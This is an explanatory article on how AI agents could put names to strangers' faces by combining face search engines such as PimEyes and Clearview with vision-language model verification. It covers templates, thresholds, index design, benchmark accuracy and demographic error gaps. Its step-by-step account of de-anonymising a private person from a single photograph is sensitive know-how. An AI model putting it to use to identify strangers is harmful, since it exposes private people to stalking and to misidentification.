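# AI agents that name strangers by combining face search engines with visual comparison

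## What does it take to put a name to a stranger's face?

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey of the field by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, defines facial recognition roughly as connecting an image of a face to an identity, or to a database entry that helps to establish one. Work on it began in the mid-1960s with a system by Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues, in which people marked landmarks on photographs by hand and a computer compared twenty distances between them, such as the width of the mouth. Neural networks became the dominant method after 2014. For most of this history, naming someone required a dedicated system and a database that its owner had filled with labelled photographs. Companies such as PimEyes and Clearview AI have since built face search engines, which find different photographs of the same face. AI developers have also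 built vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, and an AI agent can combine such a model with a face search engine.

Suppose a passenger on a commuter train photographs the woman in the opposite seat. She is a veterinary nurse and a private individual, with no fame or public role that would lead strangers to recognise her. But her employer's online staff page shows her portrait with her name under it, and a running club once posted an uncaptioned group photograph online with her in the second row. The passenger gives the train photograph to a vision-language model, whose training data contained nothing about her, and asks who she is.

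The model can describe her: about forty, short dark hair, green coat. That gets the passenger nowhere, because thousands of women fit the description. *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026), a paper on how AI agents might remember the people in a user's photographs, argues that a written description of a face has already discarded much of what makes recognition possible. And even a perfect description would not contain a name, since nobody can work out a name from the shape of a face. (A name badge on the coat would settle the matter, but then the model would only be reading.)

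A link between the face and the name must already exist somewhere. It can be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. A link stored there is called a memorised identity. The link can also be outside the model, in an index, the stored collection of images or face data that a search service compares a new photograph with. The link for the woman on the train is on the staff page rather than in the weights, so any index that covers that page can lead to it.

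### Comparing two faces

The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) divides face comparison into two tasks. Verification, or one-to-one comparison, checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks by face. Identification, or one-to-many comparison, searches an index for the person in a photograph. Checking the train photograph against the staff portrait is verification, and finding the staff portrait among millions of others is identification.

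Both tasks usually rely on a face template, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a face. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) describe how they trained Google's network on sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. They adjusted the network until the matching pair's lists were closer together than the mismatched pair's by a set margin. They then tested it on about a million photographs of people who were not in the training set. A network like this can therefore compare two photographs of the veterinary nurse even if it has never processed her face before.

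FaceNet's templates have 128 numbers, and many newer ones have 512. Four are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Photograph | Template |
|---|---|
| The woman on the train | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Her staff portrait | (0.9, 0.3, −0.3, 0.1) |
| A different woman | (−0.7, 0.5, 0.5, −0.1) |

In each list the squares add up to 1, which puts all templates on the same scale. Multiplying two templates position by position and adding the results gives a similarity score, which is 1 for identical templates. The train photograph and the staff portrait give 0.45 + 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.50. The train photograph and the photograph of the different woman give −0.35 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.10.

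*Unmasking Face Embeddings* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) compared 512-number templates from photographs of 500 celebrities. Pairs showing the same person had an average similarity score of 0.49, and pairs showing different people averaged 0.08. The scores varied enough, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.12 respectively, that some pairs of different people scored higher than some pairs of the same person.

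Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system declares a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system then wrongly accepts:

false match rate = different-person pairs accepted ÷ all different-person pairs compared

If the scores followed bell curves with the averages and spreads just given, a threshold of 0.30 would produce a false match rate of about 3 per cent and miss about 13 per cent of the true pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.45 would cut the false match rate to about 0.1 per cent but miss about 41 per cent of the true pairs. Actual scores do not follow bell curves so neatly, and these percentages do not measure any product, but every operator has to make this trade-off. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) from NIST, the US standards agency, charted false match rate against threshold so that operators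 could choose a threshold for the rate they wanted. It also noted that the rate varies with the ethnicity, age and sex of the people compared, so the same threshold exposes some groups to more false matches than others.

Each developer uses its own scale for scores (one runs from 0 to 19,000), and no standard governs what a score means. The National Academies warn against reading a score of 0.50 as a 50 per cent chance that the two women are the same. A low score is also ambiguous, because a blurred photograph of the right person can produce one.

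For identification, a search service can limit how many candidates it returns as well as how similar they must be, as Britain's National Physical Laboratory explains in a test report on a police system (NPL, 2025). If the person is in the index, she should be among the candidates, preferably at the top; otherwise, no candidate should score above the threshold. The right result for the passenger would be an empty list if the nurse's employer had never published a portrait and the running club had never posted its photograph.

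### Recall, matching and retrieval

Discussions of whether an AI model "can recognise people" tend to conflate three abilities that fail in different ways: recall of a memorised identity, general visual matching, and retrieval from an index.

Recall means producing a name from the model's weights alone. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek et al., 2022) showed that models store links between names and faces without anyone intending to teach them. CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image and is trained on pictures and text from the web. The researchers gave it several photographs of a person with a long list of possible names and recorded which name it chose. It could identify people who appeared only 75 times among 2.8 million image–caption pairs. Recall yields nothing for the woman on the train, so if the model offers a name anyway, that name is a guess.

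Models may not even rely on the face when they recall a name. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the public figure's face in famous photographs with a synthetic one and asked models who was in the picture. The models still named the original person in up to 72.7 per cent of responses, although some of them could tell that the new face was the wrong one when shown it cropped from the scene. They most likely inferred the name from the surroundings, which they could not do for a stranger in an ordinary train carriage.

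General visual matching is the ability to judge whether two images show the same person or thing without knowing who or what it is. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* by giving general models two face photographs and asking, yes or no, whether they showed the same person. The test involved no names, and several models did clearly better than guessing. A model with this ability could compare the train photograph with the staff portrait, but someone would first have to supply the portrait. If the second photograph were the running club's, a correct "yes" would still not give the passenger the woman's name.

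A model also matches faces better when it already knows the person's name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick which of four faces belonged to the same person as a reference face. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, chose correctly 83.9 per cent of the time for celebrities it could name and 65.7 per cent of the time for invented people. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The same image generator produced both sets of pictures, so differences in picture quality are unlikely to explain the gap. A good score on famous faces therefore partly measures recall and overstates how well the same model would do with the nurse. Still, the model scored far above chance on invented people, whose identities it could not have memorised.

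Retrieval supplies a set of candidates from outside, which the other two lack. A face search engine compares the template of the train photograph with the templates in its index and returns the closest. According to the National Academies, each entry comes with a name, a location or a web address, which links the face to a name. In the nurse's case it is the address of the staff page. But the search returns faces that look similar, and a similar face can belong to somebody else, so someone still has to look at the candidates and read the pages. Bellingcat's *PimEyes*, an entry in the investigative group's guide to research tools, notes that the linked pages often reveal a name, but warns that a match from such a tool is never enough to establish that two pictures show the same person.

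### The same picture or the same face

Face search is different from reverse-image search, though people often confuse the two. Reverse-image search, which is older and far more widely available, looks for copies of a picture or for pictures that resemble it as a whole. TinEye, for example, computes a compact fingerprint of the entire image and compares it with the fingerprints in its index.

Suppose the passenger posts the train photograph on a forum, and another user crops it, brightens it and posts it elsewhere. A reverse-image search can find the second post, because cropping and colour changes leave enough of the picture intact. It would not find the staff portrait, which shows the same person but was taken on another day against another background. TinEye states that it cannot find different images of the same people. A service that looks for general resemblance might return other women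 in green coats beside train windows. A face search engine can return the staff portrait because it compares only faces.

Reverse-image search can still name a person, only when somebody has already published the same picture beside a name. If the passenger had started from a saved copy of the staff portrait, the search could have led straight to the staff page. It doesn't work for a photograph taken a minute ago on a train, because nobody has published that picture yet.

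### Agents, and whom they name

A vision-language model on its own takes an input and gives an answer. An agent is a model that works in steps and can call tools, such as web search, image search or a browser. It runs a search, uses the results to choose its next action, and continues until it reaches an answer or stops. An agent with access to a face search engine can therefore retrieve candidate faces, compare them using the model's general visual ability, and read the pages where they appear, all in one process.

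The agent can also connect separate pieces of evidence, such as photographs, documents or posts, to one individual, which is called identity linkage. For example, the running club's photograph has no caption, but the club's website may list who ran that day, and the name on the staff page may be on that list. Identity linkage can strengthen a doubtful match or expose a false one, but if the first photograph was of somebody else, it can also add more details about the wrong person.

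Face search and visual comparison don't require the person to be famous, whereas recalling a name from training data very nearly does. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) searched the text attached to a large web-scraped training set for the names of some 48,000 well-known living people and found 45,829 of them. When Rubab and colleagues had CLIP choose names for faces, it was right 16 per cent of the time for people with a single photograph in a standard research collection, and 87 per cent for people with more than fifty. *NAMESAKES* (2026) found the same tendency in models that generate images from text, though the correlation between fame and memorisation was only moderate (0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). Private people's details are so scarce in training data that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity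 Dataset*, had to invent some to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information. Their test uses 400 synthetic faces with made-up biographies.

Public figures and private individuals therefore raise different questions. A model that names a head of government in a press photograph discloses little, since most viewers could do the same, and the open question is what a developer should let the model produce from its weights. Naming the woman on the train lets a stranger who has only seen her face learn her employer and probably her town. Whether she can be named depends on which photographs of her other people have published, who has indexed them, and who may search the index, and hardly at all on what is in the model's weights. Many people fall in between, such as a local head teacher or a man whom one viral video made briefly famous. Models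 recall less famous people less reliably, but a face search can succeed with one labelled photograph, such as the one the nurse's employer has already published.

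## How does a face search engine find a person's other photographs?

A face search engine does most of its work before anyone uploads a photograph. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads images from the public web. A face detector marks each face in each image, a neural network computes a template from it, and the engine stores that template with the address of the page. *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article by Vlačihová, describes Clearview AI's process in this order. PimEyes works similarly, according to *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, an interview with its owner that the German news site netzpolitik.org published in 2022. The PimEyes database contains numerical codes that represent facial features rather than photographs.

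If the running club's group photograph shows thirty runners, it produces thirty templates, all with the same page address. One of them belongs to the veterinary nurse from the train, and her staff portrait produces another. Nothing in the index connects her two entries, and neither needs to include her name. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, described his company's system similarly in ID Tech Wire's *Clearview doesn't know how many individuals are in its database*. The database held 30 billion face images at the time, but he said it had no concept of an identity and he had no way of counting the people in it.

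When the passenger uploads the train photograph, the engine uses the same network to compute a template from it. It then finds the stored templates most similar to the new one, called its nearest neighbours, and lists them from most to least similar with links to their pages.

### Comparing one face with billions

A common measure for this ranking is cosine similarity. For two templates a and b it is

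cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of products from the previous section's example, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. If the templates are pictured as arrows from a common starting point, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The four-number templates in that example all have length 1, so dividing by the lengths does not change the scores. The score of 0.50 between the train photograph and the staff portrait corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and the score of 0.10 for the different woman to about 84 degrees. Some systems, such as FaceNet, measure the distance between templates instead. For templates of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine similarity, so both measures rank the candidates in the same order.

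One such comparison takes almost no time, but each search of an index may require billions of them. ROC (2025), a vendor of face recognition software, reported that its algorithm searched a database of 12 million records in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in NIST's tests. At that pace, searching 10 billion templates would take about 20 minutes. PimEyes advertises on its home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, that it can search more than 10 billion images in under five seconds.

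An operator can close part of that gap by dividing the index among many computers that search at the same time. The other standard remedy is to avoid most of the comparisons. Suppose the operator sorts 10 billion templates into 100,000 groups of similar ones and stores an average template for each group. The engine compares the uploaded face with the 100,000 averages, then searches only the 100 closest groups, which hold about 100,000 templates each. That makes about 10.1 million comparisons instead of 10 billion, and at ROC's pace they would take little more than a second.

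Memory is a problem too. A template of 512 numbers, at four bytes per number, takes up 2,048 bytes, so 10 billion of them fill about 20 terabytes. The operator can cut each template into 64 pieces of eight numbers and replace each piece with a one-byte code for the most similar of 256 standard pieces. Each template then takes 64 bytes and the whole index 640 gigabytes, which a single large server can hold in memory. The engine makes a first selection with these rough versions and ranks the survivors again with the full templates. (The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe either company's design.)

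Both shortcuts can lose a correct match. If the nurse's portrait is in the 101st closest group, the engine never compares it with the train photograph, however similar the two are. Searching more groups reduces this risk but takes longer. PimEyes sells a "deep search" option with its most expensive plan. Bellingcat notes that the company claims this option searches the index more thoroughly, which suggests the ordinary search leaves some of the index out.

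### Why it works for people outside the training set

Developers train the network on labelled photographs of many people. One method is FaceNet's, which uses sets of three photographs. Another is to train the network to sort photographs by person, with one output for each person in the training set, and then remove the final layer, which contains those outputs. The remaining layers compute the template.

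Either way, training adjusts the network so that a person's template changes little with lighting, angle, expression or haircut, while different people get very different templates. A network trained on only ten people could achieve this by relying on accidental details, such as one of them always wearing glasses. With many thousands of people, such shortcuts stop working, and the network has to rely on measurements that separate faces in general. Because a new face is a new combination of the same features, the network can compute a usable template even for someone who was not in the training set.

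The accuracy of the measurements depends on the variety of the training photographs. If these included few people from a particular group, the network may give members of that group templates that are too similar to one another, which is one reason false match rates differ between groups.

NIST's tests depend on this ability because the agency runs developers' finished algorithms on image collections it maintains. NIST reported that its main collection in 2018 contained 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

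A face search engine doesn't need to memorise identities because the names stay on the web pages where the photographs appear. When a nurse's employer puts her portrait online, adding a single entry to the index can make her findable without retraining the network.

### PimEyes

Lucasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, two software developers in Poland, created PimEyes. Its later history comes mainly from The New York Times' *A face search engine anyone can use is alarmingly accurate* (2022). In 2020 PimEyes announced a new owner, who wished to stay anonymous, and moved its headquarters to the Seychelles. Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian academic who had met the founders while lecturing in Poland, set up a company in Dubai in December 2021 to buy PimEyes. He told the newspaper that he sold a seaside villa and borrowed from his brother to pay for the purchase. *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (2026),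 a report by netzpolitik.org, places the company in Dubai but adds that nobody seems to know exactly where it is based.

PimEyes describes itself as available to everyone, but it blocks some countries. Henkel and Kremer counted 27 in *Could Strangers Become a Thing of the Past?*, an article from October 2024. A free search shows similar faces, but only subscribers get the full addresses of the pages they came from. In Germany, a subscription at 32.90 euros a month allows up to 75 searches a day. PimEyes also runs an invitation-only product for police forces, banks and other organisations that it has verified, according to Bellingcat.

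The reported size of the PimEyes index has grown, but the figures use different units. Gobronidze spoke of at most 2.1 billion faces in 2022. *PimEyes bans children's biometric searches*, a notice from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, put the figure at nearly 3 billion faces. In Biometric Update's *Pimeyes' new tool will be able to search billions of faces* (2025), Gobronidze gave it as 3.5 billion "photographic indexes", and the PimEyes home page now lists more than 10 billion images. An image can contain several faces, and the same person can appear in many images, so these numbers can't be compared directly or used to work out how many people the service can find.

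The images come from news articles, wedding photographers' pages, review sites, blogs and pornography sites. PimEyes says it leaves out social media, but netzpolitik.org found social media photographs in the search results in 2020. A video search was due within three months of the July 2025 interview.

In that interview Gobronidze denied that PimEyes matches biometric data and said it compares general visual characteristics of images, such as geometric shapes, colour profiles, contrast and focal length. This is hard to reconcile with what the service does. When The New York Times tried PimEyes, a current portrait of a reporter led to a photograph of the same reporter dancing at a museum ten years earlier. Contrast and focal length are properties of a picture, and matching them would not produce that result. The PimEyes home page also advertises "advanced face recognition technology", and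 Gobronidze had told the newspaper that, as the founders explained it to him, a neural network mapped facial features and matched them with similar ones. The denial has legal uses, since European law sets stricter rules for biometric data.

### Clearview AI

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in the United States in 2017 (TRT World, *What do we know about the world's largest 'facial network'?*). A 2020 article in The New York Times first drew wide attention to it. In March 2020 Clearview's database held 3 billion images scraped from social networks such as Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube, according to Fortune (2020), and its clients had included Walmart and the NBA. After several lawsuits, the company cancelled the accounts of customers outside law enforcement and government.

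Access to Clearview AI is now much narrower than access to PimEyes. In a press release about its settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview said that it would continue to offer the search engine to government agencies, while private companies could buy the face recognition algorithm without the database. The passenger on the train therefore could not get a Clearview account, though they could subscribe to PimEyes. Even so, police searches on Clearview doubled within a year to 2 million, according to Biometric Update's June 2024 report *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*.

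Clearview AI reports having more than 70 billion facial images from news media, mugshot websites, public social media and thousands of other open sources, according to the company description reproduced in Police1's *Clearview AI*. Its inclusion of public social media is the main difference in coverage from PimEyes. The database has grown substantially, but more slowly than Clearview once forecast. In February 2022 the company told investors that it could have 100 billion images within a year, which would make "almost everyone in the world" identifiable, according to IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022). It had about 10 billion images at the time and was adding 1.5 billion a month, which would have brought the total to 28 billion after a year.

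Seventy billion images would average almost nine for every person alive. That average is a poor guide to how many images show a particular person, because a politician may appear in thousands and a farmer whose village has no website may appear in none.

Like PimEyes, Clearview returns pages and leaves the naming to the user. In April 2022 it said that its platform gave investigators no names, addresses or dates of birth, only matching images and links to the public websites where they appeared. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (2026) compares this statement with a patent the company had received two months earlier. The patent describes a system that would retrieve a stored profile after a match, with a name, address and telephone number. Leaving the naming to investigators is therefore a product choice rather than a technical requirement.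 Clearview has since built a prototype AI tool that would do some of the investigator's follow-up research, but says no customer has received it.

### How accurate the search is

NIST runs the main public tests of one-to-many search and reports two error rates. The false negative identification rate is how often a search for someone in the index fails to return that person. The false positive identification rate is how often a search for someone not in the index returns somebody anyway. A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate, as it does the false match rate, but raises the false negative rate. NIST also tests systems without a threshold, for investigations in which a human reviews the closest candidates. These tests more closely resemble Clearview's ordered list.

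In the August 2026 results, another vendor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), ranked first in all the mugshot tests, including NIST's largest search to date, of 12 million identities. It also ranked first on visa and border photographs, making over 40 per cent fewer identification errors than with its 2025 algorithm. This relative figure shows that the best systems are still improving quickly, but not how often they fail.

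For absolute rates on a hard task, an older round is informative. Paravision's *Performance Assessment* (2020) reports the company's results for finding people from photographs taken exactly from the side when the index held frontal portraits:

| Searches for people outside the index that returned somebody | Searches for people in the index that missed them |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 39 per cent |
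| 1 per cent | 18 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent |

These were the best results at the time, and the closest competitors had error rates nearly twice as high. Algorithms may have improved in the six years since, but the table shows how much a difficult angle can reduce accuracy.

No similar measurement exists for PimEyes. On its home page, the company claims an accuracy of 99.5 per cent in one place and 98 per cent in another, without explaining how it got either number. The best evidence comes from journalists. In 2022, The New York Times searched for the faces of a dozen of its reporters, with their consent. PimEyes found photographs of every one of them, even when the uploaded picture showed them with sunglasses or a mask, or with their face turned away. Most of the matches were correct, but the wrong matches for women often came from pornography sites. Allyn (2023), a reporter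 for the US broadcaster NPR, searched for his own face and found pictures he had not known were online. In Bellingcat's tests, low-quality images and side views often worked, but PimEyes had trouble with masks.

These trials show that PimEyes can find ordinary photographs of people with some public presence. They do not provide an error rate, because a dozen is a small sample, reporters have their pictures published more often than most people, and nobody knows how many photographs the search missed.

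### Why laboratory figures do not carry over to the web

NIST's main collection consists of portraits taken under reasonably controlled conditions, with the person facing the camera. NIST (2021) reported removing unsuitable images from the mugshot sets, mostly side views, tattoos containing faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on a wall behind the person. The removal lowered the miss rates of all the algorithms. This made sense for testing mugshot searches, but a web crawler collects such images too, and a face search engine creates a template for a face on a T-shirt just as it does for any other face.

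The laboratory index is also much smaller than the commercial ones. PimEyes claims to have about 800 times as many images as NIST's largest test had identities, and Clearview claims almost 6,000 times as many. A larger index contains more people who happen to look like the person in the photograph. Miss-rate tests also search only for people who are in the index. Nobody can know beforehand whether a stranger on a train is indexed, so an empty result may mean that the algorithm failed or that there was nothing to find.

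A face search engine doesn't have to find a particular photograph, because any photograph on a page that names the person will do. Suppose it misses each photograph 40 per cent of the time. If the misses were independent, it would miss all five photographs of someone only about 1 per cent of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). They are not fully independent, since a blurred photograph of the stranger makes every comparison harder. Still, someone with many varied pictures online is considerably easier to find than the 40 per cent miss rate suggests.

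### Whom the index leaves out

A face search engine cannot find a person who has no photographs on public pages, however good its algorithm is. Much of what people publish about themselves is on social networks, and search services often cannot access it or do not use it. TinEye, a reverse-image search engine, says it does not usually add social media images because most such sites prohibit indexing. *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*, a CNN story on ABC17 News, reports that Facebook, Google and Twitter sent Clearview cease-and-desist notices over its scraping. Ordinary crawlers also cannot reach private accounts.

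A reviewer for Dataconomy, a technology site, uploaded an eight-year-old photograph that was only on Facebook, and just one of PimEyes' 17 results showed the right person. This single casual test is weak evidence, but an engine that has few pictures of someone will fill its results with people who look similar.

Someone who stays off social media can still be in the index, because other people publish photographs of them. In The New York Times' test, PimEyes found a foreign correspondent in the blurry background of a picture of someone else at a Greek airport. Even if the nurse never posts a picture of herself, her employer and her running club have each posted one.

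The search can miss a match if either the club's photograph or the train photograph is poor. If the woman's face is only a few dozen pixels wide, its template may reflect the blur as much as her features. If the detector overlooks her face, the engine gets no template of her from that photograph.

Ageing hinders face matching less than it once did. Grother, a NIST scientist, illustrated this in slides with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, and one gave the pair such a low score that 48 per cent of pairs of different people would have scored at least as high. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 both found a strong match, with a score that fewer than one in two million different-person pairs would reach. Longer gaps are harder to match across, and children's faces change faster than adults'. But an index that covers many years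 may contain a picture of the person at close to the same age as in the search photograph, and sometimes even a very old photograph is enough. British detectives found a man who had been in hiding for more than 27 years by uploading his mugshot to PimEyes, which led them to a picture of him celebrating his retirement in Thailand.

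## How well can a general AI model tell whether two photographs show the same person?

A face search engine gives the passenger a list of pages showing people who look like the woman on the train. An agent can open the pages, but it must then decide which of the photographs, if any, show her. This is verification, but a vision-language model does it without face templates. It answers in words, or with a similarity score if asked for one, and it relies on general training on images and text rather than training to tell faces apart.

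Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel measured this ability in 27 open models, which anyone can download and run. From each of several standard collections they took 6,000 pairs of photographs. Half of the pairs showed the same person, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Thirteen of the models averaged less than 54 per cent. Qwen2-VL-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the highest average. The table shows its accuracy beside that of a specialised face recognition network on the same collections:

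| Photographs compared | Qwen2-VL-7B | Face recognition network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs (the LFW collection) | 93.28% | 99.83% |
| Both from the front | 93.11% | 99.99% |
| One from the front, one from the side | 86.93% | 98.27% |
| Different poses | 75.28% | 92.08% |
| Different ages | 71.95% | 95.45% |
| 30 years apart | 66.03% | 98.28% |
| Average | 81.10% | 97.31% |

On average, the general model made seven times as many errors as the network. The gap was widest for photographs taken 30 years apart, where the network lost little accuracy and the general model got a third of the pairs wrong. If the veterinary nurse's employer has an old portrait on its staff page, a face search may still find it, but a model like this could easily fail to confirm that it shows the nurse.

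Larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 76.60 per cent and the 32-billion-parameter version 70.29 per cent. Specialised training mattered more. A face recognition network trained on synthetic faces averaged 92.81 per cent, well ahead of every general model.

This benchmark left out commercial models because of the licences on its photograph collections. Its pictures were also cropped tightly around the face, which removes information a general model might use. A single accuracy figure does not show whether a model tends to match photographs of different people or to miss true pairs.

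### Newer models and stricter thresholds

Newer open models do much better on ordinary photographs. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200,000 pairs of uncropped LFW pictures, asking for a similarity score between 0 and 1. Google's Gemma 4 31B had an equal error rate of 1.30 per cent, and Qwen3-VL-8B had 1.52 per cent. This is the error rate at the score threshold where the share of different-person pairs wrongly accepted equals the share of same-person pairs wrongly rejected. Some of the improvement over Qwen2-VL-7B may come from the uncropped pictures.

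An equal error rate of 1.30 per cent would still let through 13 of every 1,000 pairs of different people. With a stricter threshold, the models missed far more true pairs:

| False match rate | True pairs missed by Gemma 4 31B | True pairs missed by Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.88% | 15.50% |
| 0.01% | 21.38% | 42.65% |

Part of the cause may be that the models mostly give scores in steps of 0.05. If a stranger and the right person both get 0.90, no threshold can separate them. A face recognition network produces scores in much finer steps.

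Gemma had a lower equal error rate than the three specialised networks in the same study, the best of which had 5.57 per cent, but this is only weak evidence that general models have overtaken specialised ones. The networks missed about 6 per cent of true pairs whether the false match rate was 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. A miss rate that hardly changes with the threshold suggests a fault before the comparison, such as cropping the wrong face from a picture of several people. In earlier tests on tightly cropped LFW pictures, one of these networks, AdaFace, missed less than 1 per cent of true pairs at a false match rate of 0.01 per cent (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*).

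### Commercial models and difficult pairs

The evidence on commercial models is older and less complete. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tested 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and both had much room for improvement. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that scores from multiple-choice questions with several pictures cannot be compared with ordinary verification results. An early version of ChatGPT with image input scored 93.50 per cent on LFW in a 2024 study that Estrada-Real and colleagues cite, about the same as Qwen2-VL-7B.

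LFW is a poor imitation of an agent's task, however, because most pairs of different people in it look nothing alike, whereas a face search engine returns people whom a specialised network has already scored as similar. A test by Sony and colleagues comes closer. From IJB-S, a collection with difficult angles and surveillance images, they chose 2,000 same-person pairs that AdaFace scored low and 2,000 different-person pairs that it scored high. GPT-4o was right on 74.45 per cent of the 4,000 pairs, or 78.80 per cent excluding its 221 refusals. Grok-4, from xAI, was right on only 58.60 per cent, because it wrongly matched about three quarters of the different-person pairs.

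AdaFace itself was right on 41.98 per cent of the pairs, but the researchers had chosen them because AdaFace had difficulty with them. *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison* (Sony, Jain and Ross, 2026) reports a broader test on the same collection, using 10,000 IJB-S pairs, half of which showed the same person. A commercial face recognition system matched 99.69 per cent of the same-person pairs and rejected all the others. GPT-4o matched 69.0 per cent of the same-person pairs and rejected 76.9 per cent of the others, even though the researchers had given it similarity scores from specialised networks. When they also gave it the networks' verdicts, it rejected 98.6 per cent of the different-person pairs but still matched only 75.1 per cent of the same-person pairs.

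Published tests of commercial models are out of date. *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (October 2026) still used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which have successors. The figures for commercial models may therefore understate what current ones can do. The results for Gemma 4 make a considerable improvement plausible, at least on clear photographs, but they don't show how the newest models would handle lookalikes.

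### Several photographs of each person

One photograph can mislead because of a shadow or an odd expression. If the agent has several, it can compare every photograph of one person with every photograph of the other and average the scores:

combined score = sum of all pairwise scores ÷ (m × n)

m and n are the numbers of photographs in the two sets. Four pictures of the woman on the train and five from the web would give 20 comparisons. If the errors in those comparisons were independent, averaging would reduce the random variation by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The real gain is smaller because each photograph is used in several comparisons, and averaging cannot remove an error that affects all of them.

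Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, used this method with nine open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on two collections, IJB-C and RFW. IJB-C had an average of 20.3 photographs or video frames per set. On it, FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had further trained on faces, had an equal error rate of 5.13 per cent, followed by Qwen2-VL-7B with 8.54 per cent. On RFW, which had 3.6 pictures per set, their rates were 29.46 and 34.39 per cent.

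The researchers attribute the difference to the number of photographs. That is probably part of the reason, but the collections also differ in other ways. Qwen2-VL-7B got about 32 per cent of RFW pairs wrong in the earlier yes-or-no benchmark, where it had one photograph of each person, so having three or four seems to have helped it little. Even with 20 photographs, the models were not reliable at a strict threshold. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, FaceLLM-8B found only 24 per cent of the true pairs in IJB-C.

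This averaging is slow. For each model, 10,000 comparisons between sets from IJB-C took about 20 days on a high-end graphics processor. An agent can check a short list of candidates this way, but it could not replace a face search engine by searching billions of pictures itself.

### Differences between demographic groups

Accuracy also depends on whose faces the model compares. In the yes-or-no benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B was right on 76.68 per cent of the pairs that RFW labels Caucasian, 68.35 per cent of those labelled Indian, 65.55 per cent of those labelled Asian and 60.40 per cent of those labelled African. The specialised network scored between 97.73 and 99.33 per cent on all four groups, so the photographs contain enough information to tell the people apart.

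When Öztürk and colleagues asked for scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the African group again had the highest equal error rate in all eight models whose results they could analyse. FaceLLM-8B's rate was 35.25 per cent for that group and 21.23 per cent for the Asian group. But Qwen2-VL-7B now did best on Asian faces, not Caucasian ones, probably because the equal error rate uses a threshold fitted to each group, while yes-or-no answers depend on one hidden threshold for everybody.

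An agent would normally use a single threshold, since it has no reason to know which group a stranger belongs to, and the gaps are then much larger. At the overall equal-error threshold on RFW, FaceLLM-8B's false match rates for the most and least affected groups differed by 47.8 percentage points and by a factor of 4.76. These figures imply rates of about 60 per cent for the most affected group and 13 per cent for the least. An agent would be far more likely to attach the name of someone in the most affected group to somebody else's photograph.

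The pattern does not hold across collections. On IJB-C, the Caucasian group had the highest equal error rate in five of the eight models, the reverse of what researchers often find in conventional face recognition, and the gaps were much smaller. Differences between men and women were smaller still. With FaceLLM-8B, the equal error rate was 4.82 per cent for men and 5.37 per cent for women. A model can also rank as fair because it performs badly for every group. Ovis1.5 was among the fairest models, but its error rates on RFW were close to guessing.

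### What surrounds the face

A vision-language model can use the whole picture and any text beside it, whereas a face template covers only the face. The model could link two photographs of the nurse by a scar on her hand, the same distinctive earrings, her running club's shirt or a caption naming her workplace.

Sony and colleagues tested the value of such context in 2025 by cropping the same LFW photographs at three sizes. They compared the numbers that the image-reading parts of several general models computed, without asking any questions. The table shows how many true pairs each model found at a false match rate of 0.01 per cent:

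| Model | Tight crop | Looser crop | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H-14 (general) | 64.97% | 76.83% | 81.73% |
| BLIP2 (general) | 78.85% | 82.04% | 41.92% |
| AdaFace (specialised) | 99.09% | 99.27% | 77.31% |

Ears, hair and shoulders evidently helped OpenCLIP. BLIP2 improved with a little context, then lost half its accuracy when the whole background was included. AdaFace also did worse with the whole picture, as might be expected of a model trained on tight crops.

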